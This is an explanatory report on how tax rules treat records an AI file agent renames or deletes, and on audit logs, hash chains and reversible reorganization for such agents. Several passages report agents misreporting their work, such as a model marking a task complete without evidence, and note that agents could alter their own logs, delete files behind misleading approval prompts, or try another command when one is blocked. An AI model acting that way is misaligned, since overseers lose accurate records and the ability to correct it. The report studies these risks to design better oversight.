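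The court still needs some basis for its estimate, and it may refuse to make one if the taxpayer could have kept proper records. The Andersons gave the Tax Court a binder of ledgers for their seven businesses, listing each payment's date, payee and amount, but didn't supply the invoices or receipts behind the entries. Anthony Anderson said these were in "so many boxes" that he couldn't bring them to the courtroom.

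The court treated the ledgers as argument rather than evidence. It also declined to estimate the Andersons' expenses, reasoning that Cohan probably couldn't have kept an account of his spending, whereas the Andersons could have and apparently did. After the court had them trace expenses to their bank statements, the IRS stopped disputing some of the deductions, and they got only those.

CPA Practice Advisor describes a more successful case, in which a woman had filed no returns for three years despite millions of dollars in revenue. She cited the Cohan rule, and the Tax Court generally sided with her on ordinary business expenses. It's therefore hard to predict how much the rule would help someone whose agent had deleted a year of receipts.

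Many people would like an agent to replace a heap of files with a neat list of the year's expenses, much like the Andersons' binder. Such a list is useful as an index to the receipts, but without them a court may give it no weight, even if it is accurate.

Cohan lost on a similar point in the same case. He called a witness who had kept his books, but he didn't produce the books, so the Board excluded the testimony. Judge Hand agreed and wrote that accountants may prepare estimates from documents, but never without the originals. An agent's summary of receipts has the same problem if the agent has since deleted the receipts.

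### Cars and travel

Courts can't use the Cohan rule for some of the expenses that people document most poorly. Section 274(d), printed in GovInfo's *Internal Revenue Code*, bars deductions for travel, gifts and "listed property", which includes most cars, unless the taxpayer has adequate records or evidence that corroborates the taxpayer's own account. The regulation under it, reproduced in Tax Notes' *Sec. 1.274-5T Substantiation requirements*, says that section 274(d) supersedes *Cohan*. Cohan's own claim, which was for travel and entertainment expenses, would therefore fail today. Courts still enforce this requirement, as in a recent Tax Court opinion quoted in Current Federal Tax Developments' *Substantiation, Entity Indebtedness, and Business Expense Deductibility*.

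For a car, the taxpayer has to show the date, purpose and miles of each business use, and the total miles for the year. Under the regulation, written evidence carries more weight than oral evidence, and a record carries more weight the closer to the trip it was made. A log that the taxpayer fills in weekly counts as timely, and one kept with a logging program can too.

A mileage log that an agent compiles in 2026 from notes made in 2025 therefore has the same weakness here as in court, and deleting the notes would discard the evidence that carries the most weight under the regulation.

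An agent that adds up trips can also lose dates that affect the tax. The IRS raised its standard rate for business driving from 72.5 to 76 cents a mile on 1 July 2026, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *IRS raises standard mileage rates for remainder of 2026* (2026). A thousand miles driven in the first half of that year are worth $725, and a thousand in the second half $760. If the agent's summary gives only "1,000 business miles in 2026", a reader can't tell which rate applies.

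A taxpayer with good records for only part of the year can still use them to support a deduction for the whole year by showing that the period was representative. In one of the regulation's examples, an interior decorator logs three months of driving, 75% of it for business, and uses invoices to show that work continued at the same rate. So if an agent lost nine months of a similar log, the taxpayer might not lose the whole deduction.

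Section 274(d) also exempts vehicles that are unlikely to get more than trivial personal use. A van full of fixed racks and tools might qualify, but an ordinary pickup that also takes children to school would not. Vehicles that carry passengers or goods for payment can also be exempt from the strict rule, according to Freeman Law's *Sami v. Commissioner* (2026). In either case, the court can go back to making estimates.

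### What the carpenter could lose

The carpenter claims $2,500 from the two receipts and $700 for the 1,000 business miles driven in 2025, when the standard rate was 70 cents a mile (IRS, 2024). The total deduction is $3,200.

Suppose the carpenter is single and pays a marginal rate of 24%, which in 2025 applied to taxable income above about $103,000. The table shows the cost if the IRS disallows all of the deduction or parts of it:

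| What the IRS disallows | Deduction lost | Income tax at 24% | 20% penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | $3,200 | $768 | $153.60 |
| The mileage and half the materials | $1,950 | $468 | $93.60 |
| The mileage only | $700 | $168 | $33.60 |

These figures leave out interest and self-employment tax. On the full $3,200, self-employment tax would add about $450 and increase the penalty. Many sole traders can deduct a fifth of their business income, which would lower the bill somewhat.

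The penalty isn't automatic. In *Lucas*, a 2026 U.S. Tax Court case, the IRS disallowed all of a taxpayer's reported business expenses for two years and sought 20% penalties, including $1,579 on a shortfall of $7,896. It based the penalties first on the size of the shortfall and, if that failed, on negligence. The carpenter's shortfall would be well below the $5,000 minimum for a penalty based on size, so the IRS would have to argue negligence. Failing to keep adequate records can count as negligence, but a taxpayer who had reasonable cause and acted in good faith has a defence.

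The $2,500 for materials is probably safe in any case, because the agent only renamed and moved the photographs. A renamed receipt still shows the seller, the date and the price, and usually what the customer bought. It doesn't show whether the timber went into a client's kitchen or the carpenter's own, but the receipts are still in the "Ortega kitchen" folder and the invoice supports them. The Cohan rule would matter only if the photographs were gone and the carpenter had other evidence, such as a bank statement showing a payment to the yard. Even then, a court that followed the Andersons' case could decline to apply the rule because anyone can keep a timber receipt.

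The mileage is at greater risk, though possibly not because of the agent. If miles.txt contains only the words "1,000 business miles", it never met the requirements, and tidying didn't change that. If it lists every trip with a date, distance and purpose, it is still good evidence under its new name. If the list is gone, a court can't estimate the $700 unless the van is exempt. The carpenter could still give a detailed statement, supported by direct evidence of the distances and dates, such as a client's written confirmation of each visit. The evidence of business purpose can be circumstantial.

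### If the agent deleted the receipts

The regulation lets people reconstruct their expenses from other evidence, even for cars and travel, if they lost adequate records through circumstances beyond their control, "such as destruction by fire, flood, earthquake, or other casualty". They have to show that the records existed and how they were lost.

In *Brown*, Edgar Brown had kept an expense log in the calendar on his laptop, which crashed in February 2011 when it was two or three years old. A repair shop couldn't recover the data. Brown brought the broken laptop to the trial, and the judge accepted that the loss was beyond his control. Brown could then reconstruct his travel expenses for a job search, partly from bank and credit card statements. The decision isn't a precedent for other cases, but its reasoning would apply to many people who keep their only records on one computer.

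In *Gizzi v. Commissioner* (U.S. Tax Court, 1975), a taxpayer had kept adequate vouchers for travel and entertainment but inadvertently lost them amid marital difficulties. The court held that this loss wasn't similar enough to one caused by a fire or flood. It also noted an earlier case that implied the same about records lost while moving house.

An agent's deletion resembles a laptop crash if the agent ignored an instruction and wiped the folder, but it seems closer to losing papers in a move if the carpenter clicked "Allow" without looking. Vendors' warnings that agents can delete files would make it harder to call the loss unforeseeable. Proof of what the folder used to contain would help the carpenter, because an agent's deletion may leave nothing to bring to court, whereas Edgar Brown could at least point to a broken machine.

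Taxpayers who lose records through no fault of their own must still reconstruct them. Current Federal Tax Developments' *The Perpetual Burden of Carryover Substantiation* quotes the Tax Court as saying that such a taxpayer "is not relieved from the burden of substantiation". The taxpayer in *Gizzi* failed on this ground too, because he couldn't give the dates, costs or guests for his country club parties. For the carpenter, reconstruction might mean asking the timber yard for a duplicate receipt and checking the price against the card statement. That would be easy enough in 2026 but harder in 2029, when the yard may have deleted its copy.

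### Bookkeeping by AI

The IRS doesn't seem to have published guidance on AI bookkeeping in 2025 or 2026, so the 1990s rules apply by default. Under those rules, a taxpayer who uses a third party to store records or process data remains responsible for meeting the requirements. The same presumably holds for a taxpayer who uses an AI company's agent.

The rules also concern the condition of the records more than who or what handled them. People can therefore use agents, but they have to show that any transfer was accurate and that they had reasonable controls over changes, and most home users currently couldn't show either.

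### Germany: the original content must stay visible

German law is stricter about alterations. Section 146(4) of the Fiscal Code prohibits changing an entry or record in a way that makes its original content impossible to determine. It also prohibits changes that leave it unclear whether they were made originally or later.

The Finance Ministry applies this to computers in guidance known as the GoBD, which it issued in 2019 and amended in March 2024 and July 2025. According to the guidance, keeping documents in an ordinary file system doesn't normally meet the requirement that records be unalterable unless the business takes additional measures. These can be technical, such as automatic logging, locks or saved versions, or organizational, such as access limits.

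A German carpenter who keeps receipts in a plain folder would therefore have a problem with the rule even before an agent opened the folder. An agent with permission to overwrite and delete files makes the problem worse, but it could work without breaking the rule if the system kept every earlier version.

The GoBD allow a business to convert a record, such as an Outlook email to a PDF, if the conversion doesn't change the content or restrict the tax office's ability to analyse the data by machine. If the business replaces the original, it must also document that the conversion lost nothing the business had to keep. The carpenter's agent converted the worktop email without any such check and discarded the email's headers.

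The 2025 amendment dealt largely with electronic invoices, which consist of structured data or combine it with a readable page. The business must keep the structured data in its original form, so an agent that saved the readable PDF and deleted the accompanying XML file as a duplicate would have removed the required record. German businesses must keep most invoices and receipts for eight years. If their records are unreliable, the tax office can estimate their income, which can increase their tax bill, whereas the Cohan rule only helps American taxpayers reduce theirs.

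### Britain: figures that move without retyping

Britain's Making Tax Digital programme requires affected businesses to keep digital records and file tax returns through compatible software. If they use more than one program, the data must pass between them through a "digital link", an electronic transfer that doesn't involve anyone copying the figures by hand. Linked spreadsheet cells and imported data files qualify, but copying and pasting normally doesn't.

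These links have been compulsory for value-added tax since April 2021. In April 2026 the programme expanded to income tax for sole traders and landlords with more than £50,000 of income from self-employment and property. The threshold will drop to £30,000 in 2027 and £20,000 in 2028.

An agent that reorganizes files can break a digital link between two workbooks by moving one of them. A trader who notices the error just before a deadline might type in the missing total by hand, which the rules prohibit.

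The rule is less clear when the agent supplies the total. A script that reads a value from one file and writes it to another looks like an ordinary electronic transfer. A language model that reads the value and generates it again may also satisfy the wording, because no human types the figure. But models sometimes get figures wrong when they rewrite documents, and preventing copying errors is one of the main reasons for the rule. The digital link covers only the figures. The trader must still keep the evidence behind them, generally for at least five years after the 31 January filing deadline, so a correct total on the return won't replace a receipt that the agent has deleted.

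## What must a log of an agent's work record, and what can it prove?

Much of the carpenter's trouble with courts and tax examiners comes from having no list of what the agent did. The carpenter can't show that the agent deleted only one file, or that the ledger's "IMG_2043" is now Timber Receipt.jpg. An audit trail, a time-ordered log of each operation, the record it affected, and who or what performed it, would settle both points if people had reason to trust it.

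### What goes into an entry

This is a complete entry for the timber receipt, with invented details and shortened hashes:

| Field | Entry | What it's for |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 12 May 2026, 14:02:07 UTC | Showing whether the change came before or after a lawyer's letter |
| Person | The carpenter's account on the laptop | Showing who could have given the instruction |
| Agent and model version | File agent 3.1, model of April 2026 | Checking for faults later found in that version |
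| Instruction | "tidy this up" | Showing what the person intended |
| Operation | Rename and move, succeeded | Knowing what kind of damage to look for |
| Path before | Ortega kitchen/IMG_2043.jpg | Putting the file back and matching it to the ledger |
| Path after | Ortega kitchen/Images/Timber Receipt.jpg | Finding the file now |
| Hash before | 7c1e…a94f | Identifying the exact file the agent started with |
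| Hash after | 7c1e…a94f | Showing that the picture is unchanged |
| Approval | None requested, covered by the permission for the folder | Showing whether a person looked at this change |
| Derivatives | None | Linking the file to any summary or conversion |

The two paths do most of the work. With them alone, the carpenter could rename the photograph and put it back where it was.

An entry for the worktop email would have the original's hash in one field and the new PDF's path and hash under derivatives. If the original later changed or went missing, software could then warn that the PDF no longer matched its source.

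The log would record a hash for the revised quote before the deletion and none after it. The price can't be recovered from the hash, but if Ortega produces a quote with the same hash, that quote is the file the agent deleted. A different hash proves less, since Ortega may only have re-saved the same document.

The log should record the wording of each approval prompt along with the user's answer. The carpenter clicked "Allow" for the quote, but the prompt described it as a duplicate.

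The log should also record failed operations. *Correct Is Not Governed* (Salas, 2026) describes a system for checking agents' work in which a successful retry adds a new entry and leaves the failed attempt in the history.

### PROV, PREMIS and paradata

Standard vocabularies already exist for most of what a log must record. *PROV-DM* (2013), a data model from the web standards body W3C, describes provenance in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing such as a file. According to a summary by Dublin Core, an organization that maintains metadata terms, an activity happens over time and acts on entities, and an agent bears responsibility for an activity or an entity.

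PREMIS, which the Library of Congress maintains, is the vocabulary digital archives use for preservation work. It represents each action on a file as an event with a type, a date and an outcome. Common event types are migration (conversion to a new format), deletion and fixity checks, which compare a file's current hash with an earlier one.

| In the log | PROV | PREMIS |
|---|---|---|
| The receipt before and after the move | Two entities, the second derived from the first | An object |
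| The rename and move | An activity that used one entity and generated the other | An event |
| The carpenter and the AI agent | Two agents, linked by delegation | Two agents linked to the event |
| The instruction | A plan | Details of the event |
| The PDF of the email | An entity derived from the email | An object related to the email by derivation |

PROV suits file agents well because it can treat the same photograph under two names as two entities, even though the bytes and hash are identical. Its delegation link also records that the software acted for the carpenter. "Responsibility" in PROV isn't a legal finding, so listing the AI model as an agent wouldn't shift any blame onto it.

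Some information applies to the whole session, so the log can record it once instead of in every entry. Researchers in the InterPARES project call this kind of information paradata. For a file agent, it would include the permission settings, the software maker's standing instructions to the model, and any script the agent wrote. The script is especially worth keeping because it shows whether the agent used a copying command that discards dates. Having the same model tidy the same folder again wouldn't settle this, since it might write a different script.

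### Detecting changes to the log

Anyone who can edit a log can make it tell a better story. A hash chain makes such edits detectable by calculating a value for each entry from the entry itself and the value before it:

h_i = H(h_(i−1) || e_i)

Here e_i is entry number i, H is a hash function such as SHA-256, h_(i−1) is the previous entry's hash, and || means joining two values end to end. The chain starts from a fixed value such as zero.

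A toy version can be checked with a calculator. Suppose the agent worked on the folder on three separate days in 2026, and Ortega's lawyer wrote on 10 June. The agent deleted the revised quote on 20 June, after the duty to keep it had begun, so the carpenter changes the log to read 20 May. In place of SHA-256, write the previous value in front of the date (month, then day), divide by 97 and keep the remainder:

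| Entry | Original log | Value | Altered log | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Moved the receipt, 12 May | 00 0512 | 27 | 00 0512 | 27 |
| 2. Deleted the quote, 20 June | 27 0620 | 87 | 27 0520 | 84 |
| 3. Converted the email, 1 July | 87 0701 | 29 | 84 0701 | 02 |

If the carpenter changes only the date, the second entry still has the value 87, but anyone who repeats the sum gets 84. If the carpenter changes that value to 84 as well, the third entry no longer fits.

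This remainder makes a poor hash because it has only 97 possible values. If the carpenter had chosen 23 May instead, the calculation would have given 87 again and nobody could have detected the change. SHA-256 has 2^256 possible values, and nobody knows a practical way to find a different entry with the same hash. A real chain also hashes every field in the entry.

### What a chain can't prove

But the carpenter has the whole log and can recalculate all of it. A log with the values 27, 84 and 02 is consistent. The carpenter can also drop the last entry, because the first two are still consistent with each other.

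The remedy is to keep a copy of the latest value somewhere the carpenter can't change it. If the carpenter had emailed "29" to an accountant on 1 July, that email would reveal that a log ending in 02 had been altered. A time-stamping service can also provide this check by signing a hash together with the time it received it. Either method protects only what the log contained when the value was sent. A carpenter who invents an entire log in 2027 and sends off its last value can prove that the log existed in 2027, but nothing about 2026.

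*An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) sets out which claims each of these techniques supports. A hash shows that a record matches an earlier version, though the record may still be false. A signature shows which key signed it, but the signer may have been dishonest. A recorded approval shows that somebody approved, perhaps without understanding what would happen. The paper is a draft and reports no tests, but its distinctions apply well to a folder. For example, if the agent wrongly logged the revised quote as a duplicate, a chain would preserve that error.

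A chain also can't reveal events that nobody logged. Brömme proposes measuring coverage as C = M / N, where N is the number of events that should be in the log and M is the number actually logged. N must come from a source outside the log. Suppose the log covers the six surviving Ortega files but omits the deleted quote. Taking N from the log gives C = 6/6, which hides the omission, while taking it from a list of all seven files made beforehand gives C = 6/7.

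This check is easier for file agents than for most others. Every file on the earlier list should either still be in the folder or have an entry explaining where it went. The check still misses some things, such as a file the agent created and deleted during the same session, or a copy it sent elsewhere.

### Who should write the log

Agents sometimes misreport their work, so a log that an agent writes at the end may be wrong. Such a log is the easiest kind to get, but Brömme points out that the agent under examination is then reporting its own actions. Salas treats an agent's statement that it has finished as a claim that somebody else has to check.

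In one of Salas's tests, a model marked six tasks for taking on a new supplier as complete, but one lacked the required evidence. A workflow that relied on the model's report closed the job anyway, while one that used a separate program to check the evidence kept it open. The case was invented and run only three times, so it is mainly an illustration. The checks also depend on sensible rules. In another test, one of Salas's rules rejected complete sets of documents along with the incomplete ones.

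The surrounding program, often called the harness, is better placed than the model to write the log, because every request from the model passes through it. *K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a research assistant whose agent keeps a laboratory notebook of what it thought and concluded, while the application around it separately logs what the agent did. The notebook is hash-chained, according to the paper's title, but keeping the two records separate matters more here. Each line of the application's log records the tool and its inputs, the time, the model, and the files that the action read and wrote, with a SHA-256 hash for each file.

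Scripts are hard to log because the harness records that the agent ran one but not what the script did, so the application compares the working folder before and after the run. It labels a link between an action and a file "observed" if confidence is high, "inferred" if another action might have caused the change, and "declared" if the only evidence is the model's own account. A court would find these labels useful, since people have reason to distrust an entire log if it doesn't separate guesses from observations.

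The design has limits that matter for tidying:

- It records at most 200 links to files for each action and reports how many it dropped. One script that moved 2,200 files would leave most of them out.
- It doesn't hash files larger than 512 MB, which would exclude many videos.
- It detects a change by a file's size or modified time, so it misses a rewrite that preserves both.

The agent has no tool for writing to this log, but it could presumably still alter the log by running a command. The log is a plain text file in the project folder, and the agent's commands run with the researcher's permissions. Brueckner and colleagues evaluated the assistant's research output but not the log, so there is no measurement of how often the log omits something.

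A log kept by the file system would record every rename and deletion, including those made by scripts, but wouldn't contain the instruction or the model's name. The best record would combine this log with the harness's log and keep both where the agent can't write.

### Two legal models

American regulators have required audit trails for electronic records in some industries for years. The two rules below show what a demanding reader expects, though neither applies to a carpenter.

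The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates broker-dealers, firms that trade securities. Its Rule 17a-4 used to require them to keep electronic records in a form that nobody could overwrite or erase. An amendment adopted in October 2022 also allows an ordinary, editable system if it keeps a complete audit trail. According to the SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023), the trail must include:

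- every modification and deletion of a record or any part of it
- the date and time of each action that creates, modifies or deletes the record
- the identity of the individual who did it, if applicable
- whatever else is needed to keep the record authentic and reliable, and to re-create the original if someone modifies or deletes it

The last item is the hardest to meet. The entry for the timber receipt would pass, because anyone could reverse the rename. The entry for the revised quote would fail, however carefully it was chained, because nobody can recover a document from its hash. For that entry to pass, the system would have to keep the quote itself.

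The SEC's reasons, published in the Federal Register (2022), are also relevant to choosing how to protect a folder. Firms had been maintaining unerasable archives only to satisfy the rule, while working from other systems. Even the SEC's staff usually asked for records from the working systems, unless they suspected someone had altered them. Some firms wanted a looser standard of "appropriate systems and controls", but the SEC refused because it wanted to be able to test whether a firm can produce the original.

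The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar rule for companies that keep electronic records under its regulations, such as drug makers. Section 11.10(e) of Title 21, in eCFR's *Controls for closed systems*, requires secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails that independently record actions that create, modify or delete records. A log written by the harness fits the words "computer-generated" and "independently" much better than an agent's own summary does.

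The section adds that "Record changes shall not obscure previously recorded information." Buta, writing for an association of pharmaceutical engineers, argues that this phrase and the word "secure" account for most of what the regulation requires, and that many companies wrongly think a list of who changed what is enough. By this standard, an agent may give "quote REVISED do not use.pdf" a tidier name only if the old name stays readable somewhere. The company must also keep the trail for at least as long as it keeps the record.

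These rules are strict as written, but in older guidance on clinical trials, the FDA said it would interpret them narrowly and use discretion in enforcing the audit trail requirement.

### What current products log

Syracuse University's February 2026 notice, *Claude Cowork*, said the university had switched off Cowork for staff and students mainly because Anthropic's audit logs and Compliance API, a service for retrieving records of an organization's use, didn't cover the product. The notice quoted Anthropic's advice to organizations that need audit trails: "do not enable Cowork for regulated workloads." An archived copy of Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* shows that the advice still stood on 31 March.

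The warning is now out of date and no longer appears in Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announced a beta for Enterprise customers. Hyrax's *Anthropic's Compliance API Logs Claude Code Sessions, Half a Story* (2026) gives 11 August as the date of the new access to sessions on users' computers.

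Organizations can also have Cowork stream events to their own monitoring systems, though Anthropic says this doesn't replace audit logging for compliance. The table compares both records with the entry for the timber receipt. It relies on Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* and, for the events, on the field lists in a June copy of Anthropic's *Monitoring*.

| Field | Session transcript | Event stream |
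|---|---|---|
| Time, person and model | Yes | Yes |
| Instruction | Yes | Only if an administrator turns on content capture |
| Operation and paths | As they appear in the model's requests and the results it received | Only with content capture, and shortened if long |
| File hashes | Only if the agent happened to compute them | No |
| Approval | Not a listed field | Yes, including whether a user or a setting decided |

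The main limitation, which Anthropic acknowledges, is that transcripts of sessions on a user's machine show what Claude was asked and what it returned, "not what occurred on the device". If a script moves 2,200 files and prints only "done", the transcript contains the script and the word "done".

The old names might survive in a listing the agent requested earlier. But by default the service cuts each result to 10,000 bytes, enough for about 330 filenames of 30 characters. An investigator would have to know to ask for the longer version, which goes up to about a megabyte. The transcript shows photographs and PDFs only as placeholders, and it never includes the standing instructions given to the model.

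Unlike a log on the carpenter's laptop, the transcripts can't be quietly rewritten by the user, because Anthropic records them on its own servers as requests arrive. The event stream offers less protection against this because the organization itself stores it. Anthropic says the stream's numbering can also restart when a paused session resumes, so a repeated or lower number doesn't necessarily mean that someone has tampered with it.

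A sole trader, such as a carpenter on a personal plan, has little record beyond the conversation itself, because the transcripts require an Enterprise plan and the event stream requires a Team or Enterprise plan. Organizations that qualify have to turn recording on before anyone starts work because, according to Anthropic's *Visibility*, they can't fill the gaps later.

Microsoft's rival product, Copilot Cowork, records prompts and responses in the same audit log as other Microsoft 365 activity. According to Microsoft, the log can include references to the files the agent used, and lawyers can search the full conversations. Microsoft's list of typical events includes starting a conversation, uploading a file and creating a new one, but not renaming or moving files. SharePoint and OneDrive log those operations separately, whoever performs them, which is closer to the independent record that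 a file agent needs. Audit logs can still have gaps. In August 2025, Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) reported that Microsoft had fixed one in its records of files that Copilot had opened.

### Privacy and storage

A log takes up little space, so storage is a weak reason not to keep one. At a kilobyte per entry, a log of 2,200 moves takes up 2.2 megabytes, less than many single photographs. Computing the hashes means reading every file, but a disk that reads 500 megabytes a second can read 100 gigabytes in a little over three minutes. Meeting the SEC's standard takes more storage, because it requires keeping every deleted file and every earlier version of a changed one. But an agent that only renames and moves files creates no earlier versions to store.

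Privacy is a more serious problem. Filenames alone can reveal a diagnosis, a divorce or a dismissal, and a log of old names preserves them after the files are gone. Transcripts reveal much more because they can include the text of any document the model read. Anthropic doesn't mask passwords or personal data in transcripts, which it keeps for six years by default. Its event stream omits content unless an administrator asks for it, but according to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, the stream always includes users' email addresses and the paths of the folders they connect.

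For most folders, a sensible compromise is to log paths, hashes, instructions and approvals but not the documents' contents. Such a log is enough to reverse a move or prove that a file is unchanged. It can't be used to check later what the model read, which matters if somebody disputes a summary.

Chaining makes the privacy problem slightly worse, because removing a person's name from an old entry breaks the chain. One solution is to store each entry's details separately with a long random number, and put only a hash of the two combined into the chain. Erasing the details and the number then leaves the chain intact. Filenames are short and predictable, so without the random number, anyone who guessed "dismissal letter.docx" could hash the guess and see whether it matched the one in the chain.

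## How can an agent reorganize files and keep the original order recoverable?

A good log would let the carpenter show what the agent did, but it might not be enough to restore the old folder. For that, someone has to save the old arrangement before the agent starts, and keep every file. There are several ways to do this, and those that make the fewest changes generally leave the folder less tidy.

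### Leaving the files in place

The least disruptive option is an index like an archivist's finding aid, which groups files under clear titles but leaves them where they are. The index needs upkeep because it becomes wrong as soon as somebody moves or adds a file.

An index could help agents as well as people. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) measured how Claude Code and Codex answered questions from a collection of documents, stored in one flat folder or in folders ten levels deep, with descriptive or random names. Depending on the model and layout, the agents spent 57–89% of their turns searching for files, and those turns accounted for 22–50% of the cost. In *Librarian Agents* (2026), agents answered 435 questions from the same notes in three arrangements. Putting all the notes in one flat folder didn't lower accuracy but raised the cost of finding things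 by about half. Shuffling them between folders lowered accuracy from 56% to 52%, though the drop may be partly due to chance. Folders seem to help agents mainly by shortening the search, and an index might do that without moving any files.

Tags let an agent group files in a second way without moving them. On a Mac, the carpenter could tag the hardware receipt "Receipts" and "2025 tax" and see it in both groups while it stayed in "paid". But macOS stores tags as extended attributes, so they can disappear when someone copies the file to another kind of disk. Windows doesn't support tags for every type of file.

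Links do something similar with folders. A folder called "All receipts" could hold links to photographs in 40 different job folders. A symbolic link stores the path of the original, so it breaks if the original moves. A hard link is a second name for the same file on the same disk, so it still works if the original moves, and it takes up almost no space. But some programs save a document by writing a new file in place of the old one. One name then leads to the new version and the other to the old, and the user gets no warning.

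### Making a reorganized copy

An agent can also copy the whole folder and reorganize only the copy. The carpenter gets clear names and neat folders, and the original files keep their dates and order and stay grouped as they were.

Problems start when people use both the originals and the tidy copy. If the carpenter corrects the invoice in the tidy copy, it no longer matches the original, and a year later it may be unclear which version Ortega received. Making the originals read-only prevents most of this confusion. A copy also doubles the number of places to search when a lawyer or tax examiner asks for documents.

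Apple's current file system and some Linux file systems can let a copy share its data with the original until one of them changes, so keeping a copy needn't double the space used. A copy on a separate disk takes up the full space but also protects the files if the laptop breaks.

### Could an agent work out the old order later?

Moving the originals is the most invasive option and the only one that needs a list matching each file's old path to its new one. Without that list, someone would have to rebuild the old arrangement from the documents' contents.

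In *InfoOrgBench*, Ou, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents could reconstruct an arrangement that had been removed. They took records from sources with a known hierarchy, such as meeting summaries grouped by meeting and section, and had agents sort 36 to 60 records per task back into folders. The score compares which records belong together at each level and ignores folder names.

The best of 45 combinations of model and software scored 83.2 out of 100. None scored above 78 on the meeting summaries or on discussions of software issues. The agents made more mistakes in the upper levels of the hierarchy than in the lowest groups. With meeting summaries, more than half of the agents' folders contained notes from different meetings. With design proposals, the agents often kept each proposal together but filed it under the wrong team.

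For the carpenter, that would mean keeping a receipt with its invoice but putting both under the wrong client. The test was easier than the carpenter's problem in one way. Ou and colleagues told the agents what to organize by, but nobody in 2028 would know to tell an agent that one receipt belonged in a folder called "paid".

### A procedure for moving files

This procedure assumes that the carpenter wants the originals moved, and starts from the untouched Ortega folder.

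1. **Make a manifest.** A script lists every file with its path, size, dates and hash, and saves the list where the agent can't change it. It lists folders too, including empty ones, because recovery tools can miss them. *AgentRewind* (2026), a system for undoing agents' work, doesn't restore empty folders or most file permissions. The Ortega manifest has seven files and one subfolder.
2. **Mark possible records and legal holds.** The agent asks once whether anyone expects a dispute, audit or lawsuit involving these files. If so, it leaves the originals alone and offers an index or a copy. Otherwise it flags whatever might be evidence, such as receipts, signed documents, emails and names containing a comment. It also asks what "paid" means, since the carpenter may still remember in 2026.
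3. **Propose a plan.** The plan gives the old and new path of every file. The agent hasn't changed anything yet.
4. **Stage the changes.** The agent carries out the plan somewhere separate from the real folder, so that the carpenter can look at the result and still reject it.
5. **Verify hashes and counts.** A separate script checks that every hash in the manifest appears at least as often in the staged version, and that any extra file is a listed derivative.
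6. **Let the person review it.** The agent shows the unusual changes first, such as a folder it would split up or a name it would shorten.
7. **Commit.** The agent moves the real files by renaming them on the same disk, which preserves their dates. It saves the map first and ticks off each move as it happens, so a crash halfway through doesn't leave anyone guessing.
8. **Keep the map.** One copy stays in the folder and another somewhere else, for as long as the files exist.

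The map for the Ortega folder might look like this, with worktop.eml as an invented name for the exported email:

| No. | Old path | New path |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | quote.pdf | Quotes/Signed quote.pdf |
| 2 | quote REVISED do not use.pdf | Quotes/Revised quote, do not use.pdf |
| 3 | IMG_2043.jpg | Receipts/Timber receipt.jpg |
| 4 | paid/IMG_2051.jpg | Receipts/paid/Hardware receipt.jpg |
| 5 | worktop.eml | Emails/Worktop change.eml |
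| 6 | invoice 0114.xlsx | Not moved |
| 7 | miles.txt | Not moved |
| 8 | None | Emails/Worktop change, PDF copy made by agent 12 May 2026.pdf |

The file in row 8 is a derivative, so it goes next to its source and its name shows what it is. The map also records that it came from file 5. The invoice stays where it is because its name contains the invoice number and other workbooks may link to it.

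The check in step 5 finds eight files, of which seven match the manifest and one is the listed PDF. If the agent had dropped the revised quote, the script would have reported a missing hash. But it would not have detected an error if the agent had put every file in the wrong folder, because it checks only hashes and counts. Recovering the original arrangement depends on the map.

The procedure has no step for deletion. If the agent thinks a file is redundant, it adds the file to a list for the carpenter to review on another day, because on the day of the tidying people are likely to agree to anything that makes the new folders neater.

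### Putting the old arrangement back

Suppose Ortega sues in 2027. For each of the five files that moved, a script checks that the file at the new path still has the hash in the manifest and that nothing else occupies the old path. It then recreates the "paid" folder if necessary and moves the file back under its old name. Afterwards, all seven files have their old paths, and the 21 pairs of neighbours are together again. A recreated "paid" folder would have a 2027 creation date, but the manifest still has the original date.

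Those two checks matter because people keep using their files after an agent has finished. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) tested ways to reverse agents' actions, including changes saved in Git, the version control program. When a colleague had saved something after the agent, the usual undo command removed the colleague's change from the top of the project's history and left the agent's in place in both trials. Checking first that the agent's change was still the latest prevented this. In the Ortega folder, the equivalent mistake would be to overwrite a new quote.pdf that the carpenter had saved since the tidying.

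It's often better to recreate the old arrangement as a copy than to undo the reorganization. The script can copy the seven files into a new folder, "Ortega kitchen as of 12 May 2026", under their old names and with their dates preserved where possible. The carpenter keeps working in the tidy folder and gives Ortega's lawyer the copy along with the manifest. The lawyer could still ask whether the carpenter wrote the manifest last week, so it helps if the carpenter emailed its hash to somebody in 2026.

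### How YoloFS works

Staging is the hardest step to do with ordinary tools. Zhong and colleagues, who collected the 290 reports of damage by agents, built a Linux file system for it called YoloFS, which sits between the agent and the real disk.

When an agent changes a file, YoloFS writes the new version to a separate store and leaves the original alone. When the agent renames a file, YoloFS adds a line with the old and new paths to a journal, without copying anything, and shows the agent the file in its new place. So if the agent carried out "tidy this up" on the Ortega folder, it would see Images and PDFs, while the real disk still had "paid". The user can then list the net changes and either commit them, which the agent can't do itself, or abandon the session.

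YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent what the command changed. If something looks wrong, the agent can "travel" back to an earlier snapshot. Ordinary rollback discards everything after the snapshot, which, according to YoloFS's *Design and implementation*, erases the evidence of the mistake. YoloFS therefore keeps the abandoned changes in its journal, where the user can examine them.

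Staging can't protect secrets such as passwords, because a read can't be undone. For these, YoloFS uses what Zhong and colleagues call progressive permission. If an agent tries to open a file that no rule covers, YoloFS pauses the agent and asks the user about that path. The user can answer just for that request or set a rule, from full access to none, for the file or its whole folder. The rule applies to the path whatever command the agent uses, which closes a common loophole where an agent that can't delete a file with one command tries another.

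### What the tests of YoloFS show

Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS, an experimental file system, on 11 tasks with hidden damage, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, four coding agents mostly let the damage happen or asked the user to approve a command without showing its effects. Claude Code undid the damage in eight of the tasks when it used YoloFS, although it had no extra instructions to look for problems.

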